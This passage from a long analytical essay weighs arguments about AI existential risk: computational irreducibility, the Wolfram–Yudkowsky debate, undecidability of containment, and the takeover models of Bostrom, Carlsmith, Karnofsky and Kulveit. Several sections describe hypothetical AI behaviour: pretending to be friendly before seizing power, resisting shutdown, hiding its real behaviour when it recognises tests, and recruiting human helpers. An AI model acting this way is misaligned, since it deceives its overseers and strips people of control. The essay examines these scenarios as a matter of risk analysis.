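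The conclusion may be right, but these experiments are weak evidence for it, because a larger or better-designed network might find a shortcut that another missed. Wolfram regards the failure on the three-body problem as further evidence of irreducibility, yet he describes the network he used as rather straightforward. In his notes, he says future innovations could dramatically improve the results and might even change his broader conclusions.

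*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) reported a more informative test nine months later. Transformers received ten rows of a cellular automaton and had to predict a later row without being given the rule. None of the test rules had appeared in training. A four-layer network predicted 96% of the cells correctly in the next row, but only 80% when it had to skip one row, and less than 75% when it had to skip two or three.

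Networks that Burtsev trained to predict several rows at once needed more layers to predict further ahead accurately: two for the next row, four for the second, seven for the third and ten for the fourth. This is roughly what one would expect from irreducibility, since each further step required more computation. A four-layer network did poorly when it had to skip two or three rows, even when Burtsev gave it the rule.

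But the networks did better when they wrote out each row and used it to predict the next. An AI that works this way can take as many steps as it has time for. Wolfram had already suspected in 2023 that ChatGPT could in principle carry out any computation by feeding its own text back into itself, though very inefficiently. He also points out in the 2024 essay that an AI able to run a cellular automaton's rule could predict everything the automaton does, though this would take a great deal of computation. An AI can therefore still predict irreducible systems, but it has to work through the steps, as a person would, and it can usually do so much faster.

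Researchers have since tested whether networks can also work out missing parts of a rule. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses five rules, including rule 30. During training, the researchers hid the correct result whenever certain patterns of neighbouring cells appeared. A network could learn the hidden results only indirectly, because wrong guesses about them caused errors in later, visible rows. According to the paper's title, transformers can do this. That would mean they can discover a rule from incomplete evidence, which is a large part of science, but not that they can skip the steps needed to compute what the rule produces.

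Nobody has published such a shortcut for the centre column of rule 30, although AI now helps with research on it. Condrey used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for drafting, writing scripts and finding references, and says he derived and checked the proofs himself.

Wolfram's account of how AI could help science also weakens the reassurance he draws from irreducibility. He thinks networks trained on protein structures have probably found pockets of reducibility that people did not know about. A network could also learn directly from data that human senses never encounter, such as the motions of molecules, and might find more pockets there. If an AI became much better than people at finding these pockets, it could predict and control many things that we cannot, even if it still had to compute rule 30 one row at a time.

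## The 2024 debate between Wolfram and Yudkowsky

If there is no shortcut for working out what a complicated program will do, people may be unable to predict how an advanced AI will behave, and the AI may be unable to predict the world. Wolfram and Yudkowsky argued about this irreducibility and much else in a conversation of four hours and 19 minutes, which the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published on 11 November 2024 as *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*. According to the programme's description, Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens human existence, mainly because it is hard to give a machine human values and because it may develop goals of its own. Wolfram accepted the existence of risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals as Yudkowsky fears.

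The description lists the subjects and their starting times but quotes neither man, so the details of the exchange come from listeners who wrote about it afterwards.

| Starts at | Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | AI concepts and risks | 33 |
| 0:33 | Ethics and philosophy | 21 |
| 0:55 | Truth and logic | 27 |
| 1:21 | What AI can do, and its limits | 23 |
| 1:45 | How AI systems work and behave | 66 |
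| 2:51 | Goals and alignment | 29 |
| 3:20 | How AI may develop, and how great the risk is | 53 |
| 4:13 | Economics and the spread of AI | 6 |

The first 45 minutes of the debate include two chapters on existential risk, which together last about seven minutes. Wolfram and Yudkowsky did not return to human extinction until the fourth hour.

### What it means for a machine to want something

Wolfram first asked what "wanting" means, and whether applying the word to machines treats them as if they were people. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's post on LessWrong, describes the first hour as incredibly frustrating for this reason. Wolfram and Yudkowsky later spent 21 minutes discussing two ways of explaining what an AI does, by its purpose or by its mechanism.

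A thermostat shows how the two kinds of explanation fit together. One can say that it turns on the heating to keep the room at 20 degrees, or that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit. Both are true. The explanation by purpose is useful because it predicts what will happen when something gets in the way. If someone opens a window, the heating will run for longer.

This suggests a definition of wanting that does not require feelings. A machine wants an outcome, in this sense, if it tends to bring that outcome about from many starting points and despite obstacles. A chess engine wants to win because it finds another route to victory when its opponent blocks the first. The LessWrong post similarly proposes identifying whatever steers the world towards certain arrangements and asking whether we would like those arrangements.

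Wolfram's question still matters under this definition, because systems can steer to different degrees. The thermostat can compensate for an open window, but it can't stop someone from removing its battery. Yudkowsky's argument requires a machine that steers around many kinds of obstacle, including people who try to switch it off. Whether training will produce such a machine depends on facts about AI systems, which no definition can settle.

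In an earlier discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested roughly that people might avoid the problem by building an AI that only makes predictions and leaves people to act on them. The listener had heard this suggestion and was not convinced, because people who do whatever the AI recommends carry out its plans for it. This objection is good when people cannot judge the recommendations for themselves, but weaker when they can, as with the bridge designs that Barak and Edelman would leave to AI tools.

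Wolfram also argued that an AI might have a valid physics quite unlike ours. He said that people construct their idea of space partly from how fast they think, and that a mind a million times faster might not need it. The listener agreed but thought Wolfram had missed the obvious point that we can still describe the AI's actions in our own terms. A bat finds a wall by echo and a person finds it by sight, but both can crash into it. Likewise, people can work out whether a machine would kill them without knowing how it understands space. When Wolfram asked what "bad" means, the listener thought the discussion could have continued without an answer, because nearly everyone would rather not die.

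New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) reports another reason for Wolfram's calm. He said he had long been used to dealing with computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too. This fits his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which puts the weather on a par with a brain. But the weather doesn't steer towards any outcome, however much computation it performs, and neither did the computers Wolfram was used to. His experience with those computers is therefore little evidence about machines that would.

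### Whether an arbitrary goal would be lethal

According to the LessWrong post, the conversation improved in the second hour, when Wolfram began to ask where an AI's strange goals might come from. He suggested that small accidents in training could cause unwanted behaviour later. An AI would then probably have at least one goal nobody intended, even if its developers tried to give it only good ones.

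This is close to a problem that AI safety researchers call mesa-optimisation, which the programme discussed in its fourth hour. Training selects systems for how well they perform, and a system may perform well because it pursues a goal that only coincided with good performance during training. Evolution, for example, selected people for having children and gave them a desire for sex, but contraception later let people have sex without having children.

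Wolfram then asked whether an arbitrary goal would, on average, be lethal. As the listener understood him, he compared possible goals to possible mollusc shells. In *A New Kind of Science* he had described a simple model of how shells grow and found that real molluscs have nearly all the shapes it can produce. Each shape suits some way of life. If goals are like this, a world full of AIs with odd goals might just have many niches.

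Wolfram's most important doubt, which does not depend on irreducibility, is whether most goals would be dangerous if a powerful machine pursued them. Yudkowsky's argument requires that they would be, and showing that the machine would be clever does not establish this. The comparison with shells is not very reassuring, though. Mollusc species leave room for one another because none can take over the whole sea floor, but an AI that could take most of the world's land and energy might leave no room for us, whatever its purposes were.

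The average is also the wrong measure if there will be many AIs, as Wolfram expects. The table shows the chance that at least one AI has a lethal goal, assuming each AI's chance is independent of the others'.

| Number of AIs | If 1 goal in 1,000 is lethal | If 1 goal in 100 is lethal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |

A lethal goal need not lead to a catastrophe, since the AI might be too weak to achieve it or other AIs might stop it. Copies of one model would also tend to share goals, so a million copies could count as a single draw. Developers also don't pick goals at random. They train their systems to be useful and harmless, which should make lethal goals rarer if the training works as intended. But the table shows that a world of many AIs can be dangerous even when a typical AI isn't.

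### Why a harmless goal might lead to a takeover

Yudkowsky's argument relies on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that very different goals give similar reasons to seek survival and resources. The listener accepted the thesis in general but could not see why it should apply to almost every goal. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that has to copy a strawberry cell by cell, and the listener did not see why such an AI would destroy the planet.

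A commenter on the LessWrong post answered that the task would need decades of progress in materials science and nanotechnology. A nuclear war in that time could ruin the project, so the AI would have a reason to prevent one. The listener replied that disabling the weapons would be much easier than taking over the world. The commenter disagreed, because governments would repair the weapons, build new ones from their uranium stocks, or mine more uranium. To rule out nuclear war reliably, the commenter argued, the AI would have to guard every stockpile by force or persuade every nuclear power to disarm for good, and either would take almost as much power as ruling the world.

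An example with invented numbers shows what this argument assumes. Suppose the project takes 30 years and each year brings a 1% chance of a war that ruins it. An AI that does nothing about war then has a 74% chance of success. Suppose also that a takeover would remove the risk of war if it worked and end the project if it failed. An AI that cares only about finishing the strawberry should attempt a takeover if its chance of winning is above 74%, and should otherwise leave the world alone. An AI content with a 70% chance of success would have no reason to attempt a takeover.

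So a harmless goal leads to conflict only if the AI is both very capable and unwilling to settle for a good chance of success. The listener asked about the second condition, wanting to know what would make anything useful "go that hard". The post's tentative answer is that an AI creative enough to design and run experiments for some purpose will also notice other things that hinder that purpose and try to fix them. This may well be true of some AIs, but many people are creative without behaving like this. Scientists who need a bigger budget don't usually steal the money, but they have other values and fear prison, and an AI might have no equivalent of either.

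The listener also suggested a more direct route to conflict. People would not want to run an AI that was willing to kill them all, so such an AI would have a reason to see people as a threat to its survival, even if its goal had nothing to do with them.

The listener disagreed with Yudkowsky about the main source of danger. The post attributes this danger to human error, because programmers constantly write code with bugs that appear only after release, and an AI's bug might be a wrong goal in a system too clever to stop. A commenter doubted that Yudkowsky would disagree much. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky would probably not be pessimistic if people understood their algorithms deeply enough to improve them safely. Researchers have not reached that point. An AI may learn more, think for longer or change its own design, and each of these could turn a small flaw into an unintended goal.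 This closely resembles Wolfram's suggestion about accidents in training.

### Where the two men ended up

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, reported in its newsletter of 6 February 2025 that Wolfram finished the conversation not yet convinced that AI development would cause extinction, but open to being convinced. A commenter on LessWrong called this a partial concession and added that Wolfram said he now understood Yudkowsky's point better. Wolfram also told Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations because they did not share the same intuitions. The commenter found this exasperating, since Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to do that.

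The request was still reasonable, because someone who does not already find the conclusion obvious needs to know how many goals are dangerous and how capable a machine would have to be, and cannot get either number from intuition. Nobody has since produced a calculation that both sides accept.

None of these accounts mentions Yudkowsky becoming less worried. He objects even to the phrase "AI risk", saying that nobody would call it "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. Kelly had used an asteroid in 2017 to make the opposite point, that the threat is remote. The two disagree about whether there is evidence that the danger is approaching.

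Listeners disagreed about who was to blame for the slow start. One commenter complained that Wolfram had not done the reading. Another accused him of being deliberately obtuse, and recalled Yudkowsky saying roughly that he was reporting a forest fire while Wolfram wanted to define fire. The same commenter accepted that people need definitions of agency, of wanting, and even of what will count as a human in 2070, but thought Wolfram had taken this too far. One listener wrote that Yudkowsky explains his ideas vividly, but that his style does not persuade people who are new to them and that he spends too long on contrived examples.

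Wolfram had defenders too. The blogger at New Savanna had expected the two to talk past each other but found that they worked hard to understand each other and succeeded by the fourth hour. The LessWrong post expresses frustration, but it also says that Wolfram's digressions may have been necessary, and that he was more interesting than better-prepared opponents because he pursued his question about strange goals to the end. A newcomer who tests each word before accepting the argument can also expose assumptions that its supporters no longer notice. Wolfram's question about arbitrary goals was one example, since the listener, who already believed that AI would probably kill everyone, had no good answer to it either.

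The harshest critics made a reasonable objection about irreducibility. One said Wolfram kept returning to it although Yudkowsky's argument probably doesn't depend on it. Whether that is right depends on who needs to make predictions and what they need to predict.

### Whom unpredictability favours

Unpredictability makes it harder for an AI to plan and for people to know whether the AI is safe. Wolfram acknowledged the second problem in his 2023 essay, where he wrote that nobody can guarantee that an AI will never do anything crazy. His view therefore does not support any claim to have proved that advanced AI is harmless.

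Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would kill us, even though nobody can foresee what it would do. These claims might seem to conflict, but he reconciles them with what he calls Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who thought that authors cannot portray characters much cleverer than themselves. If you could always predict a chess engine's next move, you could play as well as the engine by making that move yourself. So you can't always predict the moves of an engine that plays much better than you, but you can predict that you will lose to it.

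Predicting a result can be much easier than predicting the path to it. If a spectator guesses each of an engine's moves correctly half the time, the chance of guessing all 40 of its moves in a game is about one in a trillion. The spectator can still be very confident about who will win, because many different sequences of moves lead to the same result.

This is a good answer to the claim that unpredictable behaviour must have unpredictable consequences. The weather a month ahead and its effects are both hard to predict. A strong player's moves are also hard to predict, but their effect is predictable because the player keeps choosing moves that lead towards the same end.

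However, the chess example relies on two facts that we lack about superintelligence. We know the engine's goal, because its programmers designed it to win, and we know it usually succeeds, because we have watched engines beat people for decades. When an AI's goal is unknown, Vingean uncertainty lets us predict only that the AI will tend to achieve that goal in areas where skill decides the outcome. To conclude that humans would go extinct, Yudkowsky must also claim that most goals are bad for us, which Wolfram doubted.

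Greater intelligence also helps only where skill affects the outcome. A superintelligence would do no better than anyone else at guessing fair coin tosses, and chaos limits how far ahead it could forecast the weather. If a takeover required 20 steps in a fixed order, each with a 90% chance of working, the whole plan would work only 12% of the time. But an AI that corrected its plan after each failure, as good pinball players do, could do far better. Computational irreducibility therefore hinders a fixed plan much more than one the AI can change.

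People can also correct their plans by releasing an AI gradually, watching what it does and fixing the faults they find. This works as long as people can survive the early faults and the AI does not hide them. Yudkowsky fears that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. If he is right, unpredictability hurts people most here, because they need to know in advance that the superintelligence is safe.

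### What undecidability proves

Computer scientists have proved that some such questions have no general method of solution. The basic result, which Alan Turing proved in 1936, is that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a contrary program that reads another program's text and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own text, either prediction about it will be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

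Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. If a property of programs' results holds for some programs and not for others, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it holds. One such property is giving the answer 7 for at least one input.

In January 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They showed that no safety program could examine an AI and its input and correctly decide, in every case, whether the AI would harm people and should be blocked. Their proof takes any program and builds a new one that runs the original and then does something harmful. The new program is harmful only if the original stops. A program that could always identify harmful programs could therefore always tell which programs stop, and Turing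 proved that no program can do that.

The proof is valid, but it concerns all possible programs, and people can still verify particular ones. Three programs can serve as examples, assuming that pressing a certain button would be harmful.

| Program | Does it press the button? |
|---|---|
| Print 0 and stop | No |
| Add 1 and 1, then press the button | Yes |
| Run rule 30 and press the button if the centre column ever contains a million 0s in a row | Nobody knows |

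A cautious checker could approve the first program, reject the second, and refuse to run the third because it can't tell whether that program is harmful. Such a checker never approves a harmful program, but it also refuses some harmless ones, which may be an acceptable tradeoff.

The third program also shows that an unanswered question may not matter. If the centre column of rule 30 behaves like a series of coin tosses, a run of a million 0s will not appear for roughly 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> steps, far longer than any computer will last. We also know for certain, without running the program, that it cannot press the button in its first 999,999 steps, because a run of a million 0s needs a million cells. It can therefore be easy to guarantee what a program will not do for a limited time, even when we cannot guarantee that it will never do it.

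Engineers have verified useful software by writing it with proof in mind. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because they only had to prove something about one program, which they had designed themselves.

Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that a superintelligence, unlike an ordinary program, could presumably run any program it was given, so what it will do for every possible input is undecidable even for that one machine. This is true, but we can prove that a machine is unable to do something without predicting what it will do. If no wire connects a computer to the button, none of the programs it runs can press the button, however unpredictable they are. Similarly, an operating system can stop one program from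 reading another's memory without any prediction of what either will compute.

Advanced AI is hard to contain because people want to use its answers. An AI that can't press a button could try to persuade someone else to press it, and AI is already more persuasive than expert debaters in text conversations. People could also stop the AI from talking to anyone, but then it would be of no use to them.

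The theorems have two further limits as evidence about AI risk. First, they apply to very simple programs as much as to superintelligent ones, so they do not show that greater intelligence makes a machine harder to contain. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary spreadsheet program is harmless either, yet offices use spreadsheets every day. Second, the theorems assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could check them all, but in practice this is hopeless because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2,466</sup> possible states.

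For current AI systems, the more urgent problem is that nobody knows how to write down what a proof should establish. The engineers who verified seL4 could compare its code with an exact specification, but no such specification exists for "does not harm people". As the LessWrong post describes it, programmers make a language model by searching through a vast range of mathematical functions until they find one that does what they want, rather than by writing its rules by hand. This doesn't settle what the model will do in unusual cases. Researchers would have this problem even if every question about programs were decidable.

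### What Wolfram has said since

Wolfram said near the end of the conversation that he could not take in much of it in real time. One LessWrong commenter expected him to think it over slowly and perhaps be alarmed by the results. The commenter gave a 20% chance that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious AI research, and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic about it, but thought he would most likely stay out of the argument or remain non-committal.

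Wolfram's later publications fit that last forecast best. The 18 months ended around the middle of 2026. His essays that year on hard computations and on games between programs develop his ideas about irreducibility but don't apply them to extinction. His reissued essay on AI kept its 2023 section headings.

He also still tests definitions. In the *Future of Science Technology QA January 2 2026 Transcript*, he considers whether people could label AI-generated content. A person might use software to improve the skin tone of a face in a video, or to turn themselves into a dragon as they move in front of a camera. Wolfram thinks trying to define which of these count as AI-generated is hopeless. The objection is more useful here than in the debate, because a labeling rule has to specify which videos it covers, while a warning that everyone might die is clear enough without a definition of "wanting".

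## The reply that danger needs no single scale of intelligence

People who fear AI can accept that minds have no single ranking and that no program is unbeatable. Their main argument is that a machine is dangerous if it can achieve its goals when people try to stop it. It would need enough skill at the tasks that decide that conflict, not a higher place on a universal scale.

The argument starts with someone building an AI whose goals conflict with something people need. Which side wins depends on which skills the conflict calls for, each side's resources, and how hard people resist. An AI could have enough skill and resources to win and still be worse than people at many other things, so the argument does not require a superintelligence. Machine A in the earlier example, which was better than the human at mathematics and programming but worse at reading faces, might be enough.

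This argument doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, but people who make it disagree about which skills would be decisive and how good an AI would need to be at them.

### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom's book lists six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group as Grace's earlier notes, summarises them.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
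|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

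Bostrom expects AIs to have very different skill profiles, so he does not assume that one would have all six superpowers from the start. He counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so being a better hacker than any one person would not be enough.

An AI with one strong skill could use it to gain the others. For example, an AI that was good at AI research might build social skills for itself. In Bostrom's takeover story, researchers create a "seed" AI that gradually comes to do most of the work of improving itself and acquires the superpowers it lacks. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. The story relies on an intelligence explosion. If self-improvement were slow, people would have much longer to notice what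 the AI was missing.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans control of the planet. Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them, and he suggests that a supercomputer may have the same relation to us.

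A comment on the reading group's page suggests that people became powerful because they got better at storing and sharing knowledge, and that general intelligence may not have been the key. This would weaken the inference from brains to power, but it is not very reassuring about AI, because computers already copy and share information far better than people do.

### Carlsmith's conditions

A less demanding version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that meet three conditions:

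- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people.

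AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans its moves, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it obtained more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

Carlsmith says a system can meet these conditions without being superintelligent or even matching people at everything. He also accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but, like Felten, thinks one mind can still be more intelligent than another.

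He acknowledges that some systems meeting the conditions might be too weak to threaten anyone, even together. His full argument therefore has six premises. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems, and people will have strong incentives to do so. Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that merely look attractive to use. Some of these systems will then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Their power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

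In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He gave the first premise, that such systems will become possible, a chance of about 65%, so his original estimate implies a chance of roughly 8% that all six are true if the first one is. Someone can therefore expect very capable, power-seeking machines and still think people will probably keep control.

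An AI's success depends on its opposition as well as its own abilities. Even an excellent AI hacker would face the defences of its own time, which other AIs will have helped to build. It may need more computing power, but the factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Even if it outperforms the best individual people, it may not outperform the best organisations, which will have AI too. Carlsmith cites the engineer Eric Drexler's distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers. A machine could be far better than people at a task without gaining decisive power from it.

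### Prediction and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, define intelligence by the work it does. They compare it to an engine, since a rocket and a hamster wheel have little in common inside but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, describes this work as predicting what will happen and steering towards a chosen outcome. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than any individual can, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate.

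*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* answers that it is not. The paper agrees with critics that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But it replies that animal intelligence has no single scale either, and humans still far surpass chimpanzees. Its writers know of no reason the limits on AI would happen to fall close to the human level.

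Yudkowsky and Soares think general intelligence comes in degrees and depends on how much a mind can learn, rather than how much it already knows. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* illustrates this with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can also find her way to new places, avoid traffic, or help design another town's streets. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Without one, they cannot give a measurable threshold at which an AI becomes dangerous, which is a serious gap in their book.

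The measure of prediction can be made more exact. Suppose developers reward an AI with the probability it gave to the true answer, and it thinks rain is 80% likely. Honestly answering 80% gets an average reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while claiming certainty gets 0.8, so the AI learns to exaggerate. (The website gives 0.64 for the honest answer because it omits the 0.04 from dry days.) If developers reward the logarithm of the probability instead, the honest answer gets the highest average reward.

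This gives an objective way to compare forecasters on a fixed list of questions. It does not restore a single scale, because one forecaster may do better on weather and another on elections. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to contrast accuracy with goals. AIs that get better at predicting will tend to agree with one another, since they are all predicting the same world, but no similar pressure brings their goals together. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, and making either more skilled would not change which side he wants to win.

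Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that developers train the part of an AI that predicts but design the framework that lets it act, so they are not simply growing an uncontrollable mind. The website argues that good prediction sometimes requires steering, such as running an experiment. Reason replies that a weather model able to run experiments might forecast better but still could not control the weather. It also points out that markets both predict and steer.

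Reason is right that predicting something well does not give control over it. The definition is also too broad to identify dangerous systems by itself, because Stockfish fits it and is not dangerous. The argument depends on an AI that can steer events in many kinds of situations, has goals that conflict with ours, and can get the resources to pursue them. But the line between trained and designed parts is now less clear, because developers also train models to act in long tasks.

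### Danger without a dominant machine

An AI might not even need to be better than people at the decisive tasks if there were enough copies of it. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that the danger does not depend on superpowers or superintelligence. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* quotes his comparison with a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that if we would worry about them, we should worry about an equally large population of AIs.

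The comparison assumes that the AIs would work together against us and that someone would supply enough computers to run them. Unlike people on another planet, the AIs would be within reach, running in buildings on Earth whose owners could cut the power. This would give humans an important advantage if they noticed the attack in time and could manage without the machines.

Humans could also lose control without any attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people's work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, so they would also matter less as customers. Governments funded mainly by taxes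 on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to citizens, as is often the case with governments funded by oil revenue.

Each company or state might have good reasons to replace people, because those that refused would fall behind competitors. No AI would have to seek power or disobey its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution could rescue another. A government could support people who had lost their jobs, for example, but they would then depend on a government that no longer relied on them.

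They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may stay rich, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. They use invented figures to show how prosperity could hide a loss of influence.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 2,000 |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 6% |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 120 |

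Workers in this example earn twice as much as before, but their share of income is only a tenth of what it was. If businesses cater to those with the most money, they will give much less weight to what workers want. Workers could also become poorer if machines bid up the price of land and energy.

This version requires no hostile AI, but it requires AI to be more broadly capable than Carlsmith's does, because machines have to be a better choice than people in almost every important role. If people remained essential to food production, for example, they could bargain by refusing to work. Kelly's belief that machines will have uneven abilities is therefore a stronger objection to gradual disempowerment than to a takeover by hackers. But this unevenness would protect most people only if many of them could do the essential work, since a few thousand indispensable specialists might bargain only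 for themselves.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption behind such scenarios, that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Voters who were losing their jobs might well interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to prevent this by using their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. They may be right, but people would still have votes in the early stages, and the argument does not settle the political question of whether people would use them in time.

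*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event. In its example, the widespread use of AI displaces workers, who then cannot afford to live. Every model could pass testing before release and this danger could still arise. Preventing it would depend largely on later decisions about how to use AI and how to provide for people.

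The different versions of the argument require quite different things of AI.

| Version | How capable AI must be | Whether AI must seek power | Whether one system must dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeover story | Far beyond the rest of civilisation at strategic skills | Yes | Yes |
| Carlsmith | Better than the best humans at some tasks that give power | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Far better than people at predicting and steering in many situations | Yes | Not necessarily |
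| Karnofsky, on Cold Takes | Roughly human, but in huge numbers | Yes | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Good enough to replace people in most important roles | No | No |

Wolfram's claim that there can be no apex intelligence could directly undermine only Bostrom's story, and even that story requires only an AI that surpasses everything actually built. None of the versions requires ranking every mind on a single scale.

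### Whether an ecosystem of AIs would be safe

Kelly imagines vast numbers of small AIs working together, and Wolfram expects many AIs with no overall winner. Understanding AI, a newsletter, similarly forecast a "pluralistic and competitive economy" not very different from today's. A reader agreed that superintelligence would not arrive in a world like the present one. The reader thought that by then many other AIs would be at work and the security flaws a superintelligence might have exploited would be gone.

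Competition of this kind could make a takeover harder, because an AI trying to seize power would have to overcome rival AIs as well as people, and some of those rivals might be on our side. But Carlsmith points out that rivals can also cooperate, and people could lose out even if the AIs never stopped competing. Chimpanzees, for example, have little say in what happens to them, even though no single person or institution rules the world. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also describes a way that many superhuman AIs could gradually gain control, by accumulating power and resources.

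Rivalry between stronger parties sometimes protects a weaker one. In the decades around 1900, Siam kept its independence partly because Britain and France both found it useful as a buffer between their colonies, though it had to give up territory to each. Its neighbours Burma and Vietnam had already lost their independence. People might similarly be safe among competing AIs if enough of the most capable ones defended human interests, or if the AIs needed something that only people could provide.

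Neither Kelly nor Wolfram shows that an ecosystem of AIs would meet these conditions. Kelly says no company or government could control his swarm. Wolfram hopes for a stable equilibrium, but in his tournament of programs, no machine was unbeatable and the smallest could still lose every round. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or ways to preserve human influence in a society of many interacting people and machines. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI follow its designers' wishes would not be enough.

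### Exploiting a machine's weaknesses

If an AI is strong in some areas and weak in others, people may be able to defeat it where it is weak. In 2023, for example, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, repeatedly beat a leading Go program with a simple encircling tactic that another computer program had discovered. The Go program could beat any professional in normal play, but it failed to detect a danger that human players notice easily.

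Such weaknesses may last. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that as long as machines and brains have different designs, people will probably keep some advantages, even over extremely capable machines. But Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard. A dangerous AI that still made silly mistakes could also catch people off guard.

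People can also change the rules of a contest. Someone in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion worried that an AI that could only buy and sell shares might gather much of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets rather than tolerate this, and would make buyers sign paperwork in person on the trading floor. The AI would then lose however good it was at trading.

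This strategy fails if the AI can find people or tools that make up for its weakness. Suppose a takeover plan requires hacking, planning and running physical equipment, and the AI has independent chances of 95%, 90% and 20% of succeeding at these tasks. The plan then has a 17% chance of success. If the AI can pay people to run the equipment, and they succeed 80% of the time, the chance rises to 68%. Defenders would therefore have to watch the AI's human helpers as well as the AI itself.

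People would also have to find the weakness in time. The Go program's opponents could practise against it as often as they liked, and developers can test an AI extensively before releasing it. But an AI that recognised the tests might hide how it would behave in a real conflict, so passing them would not prove that people could beat it.

### Drexler's bounded services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposes a way to get the benefits of very capable AI without building an agent that might oppose us. He describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design chips. Others could develop and test new services, so AI could help improve AI without any one system improving itself. Together the services could do almost everything people want from a superintelligence, yet none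 would need long-term goals of its own.

In Carlsmith's terms, the services would have advanced capability, but not the dangerous combination of planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith gives several reasons developers might choose this kind of AI. At present levels of performance, tasks such as translation don't seem to need an agent that plans, and specialised systems may have little use for a detailed model of human power. Developers might also avoid building agents because they are dangerous. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue for specialised AI, though mainly because they expect it to perform better.

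But Carlsmith thinks there are strong pressures toward building AI that plans. Planning is useful for many of the tasks people want AI to do, and training a planner may be the most efficient way to get good results. Planning might also emerge as a by-product of making a system more sophisticated, whether or not its developers want it.

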